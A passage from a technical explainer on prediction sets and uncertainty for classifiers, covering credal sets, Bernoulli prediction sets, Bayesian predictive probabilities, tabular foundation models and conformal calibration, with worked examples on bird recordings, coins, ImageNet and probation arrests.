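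The credal set should contain the true probabilities, but an ordinary ensemble often spreads too little for that. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, note that independently trained members tend to cluster around the best-fitting model. They instead count a model as plausible if its likelihood, the probability it gives to all the training labels together, is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's likelihood. For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads in six of ten tosses. The best estimate is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has 82% of its likelihood, so the true value is plausible at a cut-off of 80% but not at 90%. A conventional 95% confidence interval corresponds to a cut-off of about 15%. To find plausible neural networks, they stop training each member when it reaches a different fraction of the best likelihood. They also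 start each member with a strong preference for one label, so that the members disagree completely before training.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* replaces the ensemble with one trained classifier. The method adds a constant to one label's score on every training example and finds how far the constant can move up or down before the likelihood falls below the cut-off. Adding each of the two extreme constants to that label's score on a new input gives the label's bounds. The method needs no retraining, so it works even for very large models. However, the constants are the same for all inputs, so two recordings with identical scores get identical bounds, even if one has many similar training recordings and the other has few.

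### Coverage under every member

The set can also be the smallest one that reaches 90% coverage whichever member is right. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call such sets Bernoulli prediction sets, because each label enters the set by a separate random draw with its own inclusion chance. Writing b for a label's inclusion chance and p for its probability under a member, the problem is:

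- choose every b between 0 and 1 so that the sum of all the b is as small as possible;
- for each member, keep the sum of b × p over the labels at 0.90 or more.

The b values sum to the average set size, and the b × p values sum to the coverage if that member is right. Both sums are linear in b, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the example, wren's inclusion chance is 1, and the chances r for robin and t for thrush must satisfy 0.70 + 0.25r + 0.05t = 0.90 and 0.50 + 0.15r + 0.35t = 0.90. The solution is r = 0.625 and t = 0.875.

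| Construction | Wren included | Robin included | Thrush included | Average labels | Coverage if first member is right | Coverage if second member is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 100% | 80% | 0% | 1.80 | 90% | 62% |
| Second member alone | 100% | 33% | 100% | 2.33 | 83% | 90% |
| Averaged probabilities | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.50 | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Upper bound for each label | 100% | 60% | 100% | 2.60 | 90% | 94% |
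| Coverage under every member | 100% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 2.50 | 90% | 90% |

The Bernoulli prediction set is no larger here than the set from the averaged probabilities, and no smaller set would cover 90% under both members. Any set that does also covers 90% under their average, which takes at least 2.5 labels. In other cases, requiring coverage under both members makes the set larger. If two members give probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.45) for two labels, 90% coverage takes 1.6 labels under the averaged probabilities and 1.78 under both members.

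A set that covers 90% under every member also does so under every mixture, because its coverage under a mixture is a weighted average of its coverages under the members. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) describes the same simplification for general credal sets, where checking the extreme points is enough. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, apply the requirement to sets of whole labels, without including any label at random. In the example, the only such set contains all three labels, because {wren, robin} covers 65% under the second member and {wren, thrush} covers 75% under the first.

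With a single member, Bernoulli prediction sets are equivalent to the randomised cumulative rule. Adding members can only enlarge them, since each one adds a constraint. The coverage guarantee assumes that the true probabilities are one of the members or a mixture of them, which is hard to satisfy when there are more labels than members. With three labels and two members, the mixtures form a line segment in a two-dimensional space, and the true probabilities will almost never lie exactly on it. Missing the segment does not always lower coverage. If the true probabilities are (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), the set in the example covers 92.5%, but if they are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), it covers 87.5%.

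Javanmardi and colleagues first tested the sets on 1,000 simulated inputs with five labels and ten members, where the true probabilities were always a mixture of the members'. Coverage was at least 90% for every input. They then used ensembles of neural networks on three data sets in which several people had labelled each input, and treated each label's share of the annotations as its true probability. The table shows the results at a nominal 90%, before any calibration on held-out data.

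| Data set | Possible labels | Average labels in the set | Average coverage | Inputs with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 1.09 | 90% | 52% |
| ChaosNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3 | 2.00 | 89% | 61% |
| QualityMRI (medical images) | 2 | 1.36 | 81% | 33% |

The sets should have covered at least 90% for every input, but they did so for only about half of the photographs. Average coverage on the photographs was still 90%, because sets that covered too much offset those that covered too little. On the medical images even the average was 9 points too low, so the ensembles often missed the true probabilities by a wide margin.

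In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Javanmardi and colleagues made the credal sets large enough to contain the true probabilities for a chosen share of images. On held-out images, they measured the total variation distance between one classifier's estimates and the share of annotators who chose each label. They then found the distance that covered the chosen share of these images, and included every distribution within that distance of a new estimate. When the credal sets contained the true probabilities for 70% of images, the label sets had 1.18 labels on average, and 84% of images had at least 90% coverage. The average rose to 1.72 labels at 80% and to 6.55 of the ten labels at 90%, where average coverage was almost 100%. A few images with badly wrong estimates determined the distance for every image, which made most sets much larger than necessary.

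### Simulating the shortfall

The remaining method estimates the shortfall by simulation and raises the nominal level to offset it. Tian and colleagues describe a version for numerical outcomes, the calibration bootstrap, which Rudolf Beran proposed in 1990. For a classifier, the steps would be:

1. Draw a new label for every training input from the fitted classifier's probabilities.
2. Train a new classifier on these simulated labels.
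3. For an input of interest, draw a label from the original classifier's probabilities.
4. Record the lowest nominal level at which the new classifier's set would include this label.
5. Repeat many times, and use the 90th percentile of the recorded levels as the new nominal level.

In the simulation, the original classifier's probabilities are the true ones, so we can measure the shortfall in coverage. Beran proved that, under regularity conditions, the remaining coverage error is of order 1/n² instead of 1/n. In the normal example with ten values, the simulation raises the nominal level from 95% to about 98.2%, which gives exactly the correct interval.

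Suppose eight of ten tosses of the bent coin land heads. In simulated samples from a coin with a heads probability of 0.80, randomised 90% plug-in sets cover 86.4%. Raising the nominal level to 93.1% brings the simulated coverage to 90%. The Taylor expansion for the coin gives a shortfall of 0.4/n, or 0.04 for ten tosses, so correcting by that formula would raise the nominal level to 94%. This method needs no simulation, but a closed-form formula is rarely available.

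If all ten tosses land heads, the simulation fails for the same reason as resampling. It shows no shortfall, so the nominal level stays at 90% while the real coverage is 72%. A flexible classifier that has memorised its training data causes a milder version of this problem. Its estimates are too extreme, so the simulated labels are less noisy than the real ones and the simulated shortfall is too small. Raising the nominal level may do little for such a classifier. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.0001, the label is likely to enter the set only at levels close to 99.99%.

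### The posterior predictive distribution

The Bayesian approach builds sampling uncertainty into the probabilities. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, and averaging the predictions over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution. Tian and colleagues note that in 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived such a distribution for repeated trials. If all probabilities of heads from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the predictive probability of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. Eight heads in ten tosses give 9/12 = 0.75, instead of the observed frequency of 0.80.

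If the prior is correct, sets built from these probabilities need no further widening, because the probabilities already account for sampling uncertainty. Suppose a bag holds coins whose heads probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and predicts the eleventh toss. Among coins that land heads eight times out of ten, the next toss lands heads exactly 75% of the time. A randomised 90% set built from that probability therefore contains the next toss exactly 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other number of heads.

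This guarantee holds on average over the coins in the bag. For a coin with a heads probability of 0.80, coverage happens to be 90.0%, compared with 86.4% for the plug-in sets. Coverage is about 87% for a heads probability of 0.60 and about 95% for 0.95.

The prior matters more with many labels. In the earlier leaf with 20 recordings and ten equally common species, adding one to each count gives a species with no recordings there a probability of 1/30. Randomised 90% sets then cover about 79%, up from about 70% for the plug-in sets. Adding one corresponds to a prior under which all combinations of the ten probabilities are equally likely and the most common species has an average share of 29%. A leaf where every species has a share of 10% is atypical under this prior, so the sets are too small for it.

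Caprio and colleagues use networks that apply the same rule to each input separately. The network estimates how many training examples of each label resemble the input, and the method adds one to each estimate. If the network estimates 14 wrens, 5 robins and 1 thrush, the probabilities are 15/23, 6/23 and 2/23, or about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. The randomised 90% set then has 1.95 labels on average, compared with 1.8 without adding one to each estimate. With a thousand times as many similar recordings in the same proportions, the average would be almost exactly 1.8. However, the counts are a trained network's estimates, and Caprio and colleagues caution that treating them as a calibrated measure of uncertainty requires separate justification.

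### Tabular foundation models

Computing the posterior average is impractical for most classifiers. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are large neural networks trained to approximate it. They learn from a huge number of artificial data tables, generated from a chosen prior, by predicting hidden outcomes from the remaining rows. The posterior average is the prediction with the lowest expected log loss, so a perfectly trained network would output it. The network can then be applied to a new table without further training, given the labelled rows and the new inputs.

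If the real table resembles the artificial ones, the predictions should have the right coverage without correction. Most of the direct evidence comes from regression. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with older methods on 81 regression data sets, with at most 5,000 training rows each. The foundation models' 90% intervals typically covered close to 90% of outcomes, although two versions of TabPFN fell somewhat short. XGBoost's intervals were the widest but covered far too little. The foundation models' intervals covered slightly less in regions of the inputs chosen for poor coverage.

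*Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting ground conditions between a few test sites. TabPFN's 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the true values on average, while intervals from a specialised neural network with dropout left on at prediction time covered 13.9%.

Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, found larger gaps. They tested two recent models on nine simulated problems and a data set of academic journals, with 1,536 labelled rows and a nominal coverage of 95%.

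| Coverage at a nominal 95% | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the simulated problems | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Lowest simulated problem | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Highest simulated problem | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| Journal data | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Several of the simulated problems have rapidly oscillating curves or occasional bursts of large noise, which may be rare in the tables used for training. Park and colleagues chose three of them during earlier exploratory tests, so the average may overstate the usual gap. They say a mismatch between the training tables and the real task could make predictions inaccurate, but leave measuring it to future work.

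For classification, Zhao and colleagues measured calibration error on 160 data sets instead of the coverage of label sets. Ten of the eleven foundation models ranked ahead of XGBoost and the other older methods. The foundation models can average several predictions for the same input. Averaging 32 predictions instead of using one raised the median accuracy of all eleven, but improved the calibration of individual labels' probabilities for only five. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested earlier models on 112 classification data sets in *High Performance, Low Reliability*. Even after calibration on held-out data, the foundation models' coverage was less even across label sets of different sizes than that of gradient-boosted trees.

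Resampling does not reliably measure these models' uncertainty. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that confidence intervals based on a normal approximation were systematically too narrow for TabPFN's estimate of the average outcome. This may be because naive resampling poorly captures the variation of such a nonlinear model.

### Errors that all members share

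None of the four methods can correct an error that all members share, such as one from a biased sample. Suppose every member gives wren a probability between 0.94 and 0.96, but only 80% of such recordings are wrens. The average is 0.95, and randomised 90% sets built from it cover 0.9 × 80% / 0.95, or about 76%. Using upper bounds for each label, or requiring coverage under every member, raises this only to about 77%, because the members hardly disagree. The simulated label is wren about 95% of the time, so the simulation shows almost no shortfall. Whole-label sets always include wren, but they still cover only 80%.

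A Bayesian average has the same weakness, because all the parameter sets it averages over share the same prior and model. Even without a shared error, none of the four methods guarantees 90% coverage, because each relies on an estimate of the sampling uncertainty that may be too small. To check whether the sets are wide enough, one has to compare them with labels not used in training.

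## Conformal calibration on held-out data

Labels kept out of training can show that prediction sets are too small, and they can also be used to correct them. Conformal calibration uses these labels to choose the cut-off for including a class, so that the sets reach their nominal coverage on average. It works with any classifier, but a poor classifier needs larger sets.

### The split procedure

The simplest version, split conformal calibration, uses one part of the labelled data for training and another for calibration. For a nominal coverage of 90% and n calibration examples, the steps are:

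1. Train the classifier on the training part, including any tuning, early stopping and rescaling of the probabilities.
2. Choose a score that is higher the worse a label fits an input. The simplest is one minus the label's estimated probability.
3. Calculate the score of the true label for each calibration example.
4. Multiply n + 1 by 0.9 and round up to get k. The cut-off is the k-th smallest score.
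5. For a new input, calculate the score of every possible label and keep the labels whose scores are at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the calibration part has nine recordings, and the classifier assigns their true species the probabilities 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.21. The scores are then 0.03, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.79. Since 10 × 0.9 = 9, the cut-off is the ninth smallest score, 0.79. A new recording with estimates of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for wren, robin and thrush has scores of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so its set is {wren, robin}.

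For 90% nominal coverage with 100 calibration examples, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the cut-off is the 91st smallest score. With eight examples, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every prediction set contains all the labels. A finite cut-off therefore requires at least nine calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

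### Why the sets reach their coverage

We rank the true-label scores of 100 calibration recordings and one new recording from smallest to largest, assuming for now that no two are equal. If the new score is below the cut-off, at most 90 calibration scores are lower, so its rank is at most 91. If it is above the cut-off, at least 91 calibration scores are lower, so its rank is at least 92. The set therefore contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the 91 smallest.

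The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 101 recordings is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks, so the chance that it is among the 91 smallest is 91/101, or 90.1%. In general, coverage is at least 90% and, without ties, at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it. The procedure uses n + 1 because taking the 90th smallest score instead of the 91st would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%.

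Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the calibration data are ten recordings of each of ten birds and the new recording is of an eleventh bird, because the new recording differs systematically from the others. It also fails if the population changes after calibration.

### Training error becomes set size

This proof holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the score is a rule fixed without using the calibration labels. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise. The prediction sets are then random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the nominal coverage but useless.

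Sampling error in training therefore no longer lowers average coverage, but it makes the sets larger. In the earlier example of a leaf with ten equally common species, the plug-in sets had about seven labels. If all inputs were like this, calibrated sets would need nine labels on average.

On real photographs, calibration can enlarge the sets only slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2020) calibrated the cumulative rule on ImageNet for the nine networks whose plug-in sets covered slightly too little. Coverage rose to 90%, and the average set grew from 9.8 to 10.4 labels for ResNet152 and from 17.1 to 19.7 for ResNeXt101. For Inception, which had the largest coverage gap, it grew from 75 to 89.

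### One calibration set or many

The 90.1% is an average over both the new input and the draw of the calibration set. For one particular calibration set, the coverage on all future inputs is fixed and may be above or below 90%. Across calibration sets, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1) × 0.1 rounded down. Vladimir Vovk derived this result, and Angelopoulos and Bates present it. With 100 calibration examples, the parameters are 91 and 10, and the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, it is 0.95 points.

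With 100 calibration examples, about 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 5.5% give coverage below 85%. Someone who wants to be 95% confident of reaching 90% has to use a higher cut-off. If the cut-off is the kth smallest calibration score, coverage is below 90% only when at least k calibration scores fall below the level that 90% of true labels score below. Each calibration score has a 90% chance of falling below that level, so coverage is too low 45% of the time with the 91st score as the cut-off, but only 2.4% of the time with the 96th.

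| Calibration examples | Usual cut-off | Standard deviation of coverage | Cut-off for 95% confidence | Average coverage with that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st score | 3.0 points | 96th score | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 0.95 points | 916th score | 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st score | 0.30 points | 9,050th score | 90.5% |

This confidence requires 5 extra percentage points of average coverage with 100 calibration examples, but only half a point with 10,000. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

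Measured coverage also varies because the test set is finite. MAPIE's *Plot prediction sets*, an example from a software library for conformal methods, uses 200 points for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. At a nominal 95%, the measured coverage was 98%. The finite calibration and test sets together give a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so this result is not evidence that the sets cover more than 95%. The classifier counts labels among the ten nearest training points, so many scores may also tie, which would raise coverage a little.

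### Three scores

The guarantee holds for any score, but the score determines how large the sets are. Using one minus the estimated probability as the score gives the threshold rule with a calibrated cut-off. Sadinle and colleagues proved that this rule gives the smallest sets on average when the estimated probabilities are correct.

Romano and colleagues proposed a score based on the cumulative rule, which produces sets called adaptive prediction sets. A label's score is the total estimated probability of all labels at least as probable as it is. In their version, a random draw decides how much of the label's own probability counts. If the estimated probabilities were exactly right, the cut-off would be close to 0.90 and the sets would approach the oracle sets. For an overconfident classifier, the cut-off might be 0.93, meaning that sets with a total estimated probability of 93% contain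 the true label 90% of the time.

The regularised score of Angelopoulos and colleagues adds a penalty for each position a label ranks below a chosen rank. The table gives the scores for the noisy recording, with a penalty of 0.1 for each position below the first and no random draw.

| Score | Wren (0.70) | Robin (0.25) | Thrush (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Cumulative | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
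| Regularised | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Each score has its own cut-off, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

Romano and colleagues introduced the cumulative score to avoid the threshold rule's low coverage on hard inputs. In their simulations with ten labels, cumulative sets were only slightly larger than threshold sets when both used estimated probabilities. With a thousand labels, the difference can be much larger.

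### Why unlikely labels inflate the sets

Suppose a network gives a photograph's two most likely labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, and divides the remaining 0.20 equally among 200 others. If the cut-off for the cumulative score is 0.95, the set contains 152 labels, including 150 of the unlikely ones. With the regularised score and a cut-off of 1.2, the set contains four labels, because the fourth has a score of 0.802 + 0.3 = 1.102 and the fifth has a score of 1.203.

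The cut-off for the cumulative score is high because some calibration images have their true label far down the list, where the order of the labels is mostly noise. These images have scores close to 1, which raise the cut-off for every image. The penalty increases the scores of labels far down the list, so the sets depend less on their poorly estimated probabilities.

The table shows the 2020 results for five of the nine ImageNet networks, all with coverage of about 90%. In the comparison column, every image's prediction set contains the same number of most probable labels, except for a random choice between two neighbouring numbers to reach exactly 90% coverage.

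| Network | Average labels, same number for every image | Average labels, cumulative | Average labels, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt101 | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet152 | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet50 | 3.14 | 12.3 | 2.57 |
| ShuffleNet | 6.46 | 31.9 | 5.05 |
| Inception | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

For ResNeXt101, the penalty reduced the average set from 19.7 labels to 2.0 without losing coverage. On the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2, it reduced the average from 50.8 to 6.2. Once the penalty is large enough, its exact value has little effect on the average set size. For ResNet152, with the penalty starting at the second label, the average was 11.2 labels with no penalty, 3.6 with a penalty of 0.01, 2.1 with 0.2 and 2.2 with 1.0. But a large penalty mainly shortens the sets for hard images, so those sets contain the true label less often.

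### More recent comparisons

The regularised score has not had an advantage in every comparison. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compared scores for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. One of them, SAPS, comes from *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) and uses only the highest probability and the ranks of the other labels.

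| Score, ResNet50 on ImageNet | Average labels at 90%, 2020 | Average labels at 90%, 2026 | At 95%, 2026 | At 99%, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 12.3 | 1.60 | 3.99 | 39.1 |
| Regularised | 2.57 | 1.77 | 4.22 | 37.0 |
| SAPS | not tested | 1.67 | 3.67 | 36.0 |

The cumulative sets at 90% were just over an eighth as large in 2026 as in 2020. In 2026 they were also slightly smaller than the regularised sets. The two experiments may have used different trained versions of the network, and part of the difference may come from the softmax temperature. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) varied the temperature on ImageNet and found that, between 0.4 and 1.3, lower values made the probabilities more extreme and gave smaller cumulative and regularised sets. At 0.2 and below, the cumulative sets grew again.

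*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) offers an explanation for why temperature scaling can improve the probabilities of an overconfident network and still enlarge its calibrated cumulative sets. A temperature above 1 spreads out the probabilities of typical images more than those of the hard images that determine the cut-off, so typical images need more labels to reach it. In one experiment with SAPS, by contrast, the sets were smallest at a temperature of 1.3, which also gave the lowest calibration error.

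Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, averaged set size over many nominal levels, from 99.9% down to the classifier's own accuracy. These averages are larger than the set sizes at 90% because the strictest levels need very large sets. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average was 15.5 labels with the cumulative score, 9.9 with the regularised score and 8.5 with a close relative of the threshold score. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the averages were 25.8, 11.4 and 8.9.

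The penalty can also enlarge the sets when there are few labels. On the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the ResNet50's sets averaged 1.35 labels with the regularised score and 1.19 with the cumulative one, although Boman used the same penalty setting throughout without tuning it. Boman also found that both scores gave smaller sets without the random draw. Calibration makes the draw unnecessary because the cut-off already allows for rounding to whole labels.

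With few labels, a small change in the rule for building the sets can matter more than the score. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared scores on aerial photographs, and the threshold score gave the smallest sets at a nominal 90%. The cumulative and regularised scores gave sets of about 2.3 labels, with median coverage just under 95%. Without ties, average coverage can exceed the nominal level by at most 1/(n + 1), so the rule used to build the sets probably differed slightly from the one used to compute the scores. A common variant, for example, always includes the label that crosses the cut-off, to avoid empty sets.

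Akhavan Attar and colleagues also tried to use information that the softmax discards. In their example, a network's highest probabilities for two images were 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the true label of the second only 27th. The scores before the softmax, called logits, were much higher for the first image, which suggests that the network had learned more about images like it. Multiplying each label's conformal score by a factor that grows with the overall level of the logits cut the cumulative sets on ImageNet from 39.1 to 32.9 labels at 99%, but enlarged them slightly at 90%, from 1.60 to 1.66.

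### Predicting arrests on probation

Kuchibhotla and Berk's probation study shows the drawbacks of calibrating a boosted classifier. The data cover 102,555 people who began probation in one large urban jurisdiction between 2009 and 2013, with 17 predictors, such as age and earlier arrests, and two years of follow-up. The XGBoost classifier described earlier predicts no arrest, a nonviolent arrest or a violent arrest.

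An outcome's score is the total estimated probability of the outcomes more probable than it. For example, one person's estimated probabilities were 0.19 for no arrest, 0.24 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.56 for a violent one. The scores are 0 for a violent arrest, 0.56 for a nonviolent one and 0.80 for no arrest. The cut-off for 95% coverage was 0.74, so this person's set contains both kinds of arrest. The cut-off for 70% coverage was 0.40, so the set contains only a violent arrest.

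The most probable outcome was correct for 62% of people. Prediction sets needed an average of 1.24 of the three possible outcomes to reach 70% coverage, and 2.32 to reach 95%. At 95% coverage, nobody had a set with only one outcome, and 32% of people had sets with all three, which rule nothing out. The deliberate distortion of the classifier's probabilities does not affect the coverage guarantee.

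Kuchibhotla and Berk counted these sizes on the same 51,277 people who determined the cut-offs and did not measure coverage on a third group, so the 95% figure relies on the conformal guarantee. With so many calibration examples, the standard deviation of the coverage is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the main risk is that later probationers differ from those in the data.

Using a separate cut-off for each predicted outcome reduced the average set at 95% from 2.32 to 2.19 outcomes. Sets became smaller for people predicted to have no arrest, and 20% of them now had only one outcome in their set. Among people predicted to have a violent arrest, the share whose set contained all three outcomes rose from 49% to 73%. At 70%, the separate cut-offs increased the average set from 1.24 to 1.36 outcomes.

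### Calibrating on training data

Calibrating on the training examples can bring back the whole coverage gap. Suppose a network has memorised its training data, and its estimated probability of the true label is at least 0.98 for 90% of the training examples. The cut-off for the threshold score is then about 0.02. If the estimate is that high for only 60% of new inputs, coverage is 60%. A new input's score is not exchangeable with the training scores, because training made those scores small.

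Reusing validation data for calibration also makes prediction sets cover too little, though usually by less than reusing training data does. Setting examples aside for calibration leaves fewer for training, which is a drawback when data are scarce. Resampling methods can reduce this loss by using each example for both training and calibration, while scoring it only with models that were not trained on it.

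### Choosing the model or score on the calibration data

Trying several models or scores on the calibration data and keeping the one with the smallest sets also lowers coverage. Its sets may be small because the score is good, or because the calibration examples happened to be easy for it. Suppose the target is 90% and ten scores are equally good, with independent chance errors. The lowest of the ten coverages is then typically about 85% with 100 calibration examples and about 88.5% with 1,000. Real candidates usually make similar errors, so the loss should be smaller.

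The remedy is to tune on one part of the held-out data and calibrate on another. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the penalty of their regularised score on tuning data. They fitted the softmax temperature on the 20,000 calibration images, but this did no visible harm, since the temperature is a single number. Coverage was still 90.0%.

### Too few examples of a label

A single cut-off can cover common labels well and rare labels badly. As a remedy, Angelopoulos and Bates describe calculating a separate cut-off for each label from that label's calibration examples. Each label then has its own 90% coverage guarantee, but also needs enough calibration examples of its own.

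With fewer than nine examples of a label, the correct cut-off is infinite, so every prediction set includes that label. Using the largest of five scores instead gives the label an average coverage of 5/6, or 83%. With nine to 18 examples, the cut-off is the largest score, so a single unusual example can make it very high.

Boman measured the drawback on CIFAR-100 after cutting ten of its 100 categories to a tenth of their usual number of examples. Each rare category then made up about 0.1% of the data. With separate cut-offs at 90%, each rare category appeared in 7% to 28% of the prediction sets, depending on the score. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, one rare category made up 1.1% of the data and appeared in only 1.2% to 1.6% of the sets.

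### Wrong labels in the calibration data

Random labelling errors in the calibration data usually make the sets too large. Suppose there are K possible labels, and a share e of the calibration labels has been replaced by labels drawn at random from all K. If the sets contain s labels on average, they contain such a random label with probability s/K. Calibration fixes the coverage of the recorded labels at 90%, so the coverage c of the true labels satisfies

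(1 − e) × c + e × s/K = 0.9.

The true coverage therefore exceeds 90% by e/(1 − e) × (0.9 − s/K). With ten possible labels (K = 10), 10% random labels (e = 0.1) and two labels per set (s = 2), the excess is 0.111 × 0.7, or 7.8 points, so the true coverage is 97.8%.

The sets grow quickly as label errors increase. If 20% of the recorded labels are random, sets of s out of K possible labels that always contain the true label cover the other 80%, plus a fraction s/K of the random ones. To reach 90% coverage, the sets must include half of all possible labels.

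*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives the same formula for a method that updates the cut-off after each new label. Coverage of the true labels falls below 90% only if the average set contains more than 90% of all the labels. A trained classifier rarely needs sets that large, so the experiments used an untrained network to test this case.

When label errors are not random, the sets can cover too much or too little. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that calibration with wrong labels is typically safe, because the sets cover too much, and that the few failures involve adversarial errors. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) is more cautious, proving that either can happen, depending on whether the recorded labels tend to have higher or lower scores than the true ones.

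Undercoverage can occur without an adversary. Suppose 5% of recordings are of the young robins from the earlier example, which both the labellers and the classifier mistake for wrens. Calibration still gives 90% coverage of the recorded labels, but the true coverage is about 85%, because the sets for young robins contain "wren" and not "robin".

If the errors are random and their rate is known, the formula also gives a correction. In the example with ten labels and 10% random labels, sets with 90% true coverage cover a fraction 0.81 + 0.01 × s of the recorded labels. The user can calculate s for any cut-off without labels, then find the cut-off at which the measured coverage of the recorded labels equals this fraction. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this kind of correction for data that people scramble before sharing, where the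 error rate is known by design.

This correction treats the measured coverage of the recorded labels as exact, so a strict guarantee needs an extra margin. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) finds that the margins from earlier methods are too wide to be useful when there are many classes, and derives a narrower one. In its experiments, the prediction sets reached the required coverage even without a margin. All of this assumes that labeling errors depend only on the true label, so it would not help with the young robins, where the error depends on the recording.

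## Combining resampling with conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration reaches its nominal coverage on average, but holding out half the data for calibration roughly doubles the sampling error of a simple model. Calibration then needs larger prediction sets to compensate for the weaker classifier. Resampling lessens this problem because each example can help train some models and calibrate others.

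Agarwal and colleagues compared two versions of their method, PCS-UQ, by building 90% intervals around numerical predictions on 17 data sets. The early version trained bootstrap models on one part of the data and calibrated on a fixed held-out part. The current version resamples all the data and calibrates each example with the models that did not train on it. Its intervals were 14% to 29% narrower on the four smallest data sets (768 to 1,503 rows) and 1% to 13% narrower on the four largest (20,640 to 53,940 rows). Both versions had coverage close to 90%.

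### Retraining with every candidate label

Full conformal prediction uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. For each new input and each possible label, the steps are:

1. Add the new input to the labelled data with the candidate label, such as robin.
2. Train the classifier on this enlarged data set.
3. Use that classifier to score the label of every example, including the new one. As before, a high score means a poor fit.
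4. Keep robin in the set if more than 10% of all the scores, counting its own, are at least as high as its score.

When the candidate label is the true label, training treats the new example the same way as all the others. Its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and coverage is at least 90%. The proof requires a training procedure that does not depend on the order of the examples.

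The bent coin shows how this allows for sampling uncertainty. If all ten tosses land heads, adding an eleventh toss labelled tails gives one tail in 11, or 9%, so tails is left out of the set. If one of the ten tosses lands tails, the enlarged data have two tails in 11, or 18%, and tails is included. The set is {heads} only after ten heads, which happens 11% of the time, whereas the plug-in set is {heads} 38% of the time. Average coverage is about 98%, compared with 92% for the plug-in sets. Some of the excess coverage comes from rounding up to whole labels.

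The method stays valid even if the classifier memorises its training data, but the sets become useless because they exclude few labels. Such a classifier learns any candidate label as easily as the real ones, so all the scores are nearly equal.

The main drawback is the amount of training. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, note that full conformal prediction fits one model for each pair of test input and label. With 1,000 test inputs and 100 labels, that is 100,000 models.

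### Leaving out one example at a time

The jackknife+ trains one model for each labelled example, leaving that example out. It originally gave intervals for numerical outcomes, and Romano and colleagues adapted it to label sets. To decide whether robin belongs in the set for a new recording, the user compares two scores from each model, one for the left-out example's true label and one for "robin" on the new recording. With 100 labelled examples, the user excludes robin if its score is higher in at least 91 of the 100 comparisons.

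This rule has a weaker guarantee than split calibration, although the two look the same. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves that the miss rate is at most twice the nominal one, whatever the data and the training algorithm, so coverage is at least 80% at a nominal 90%.

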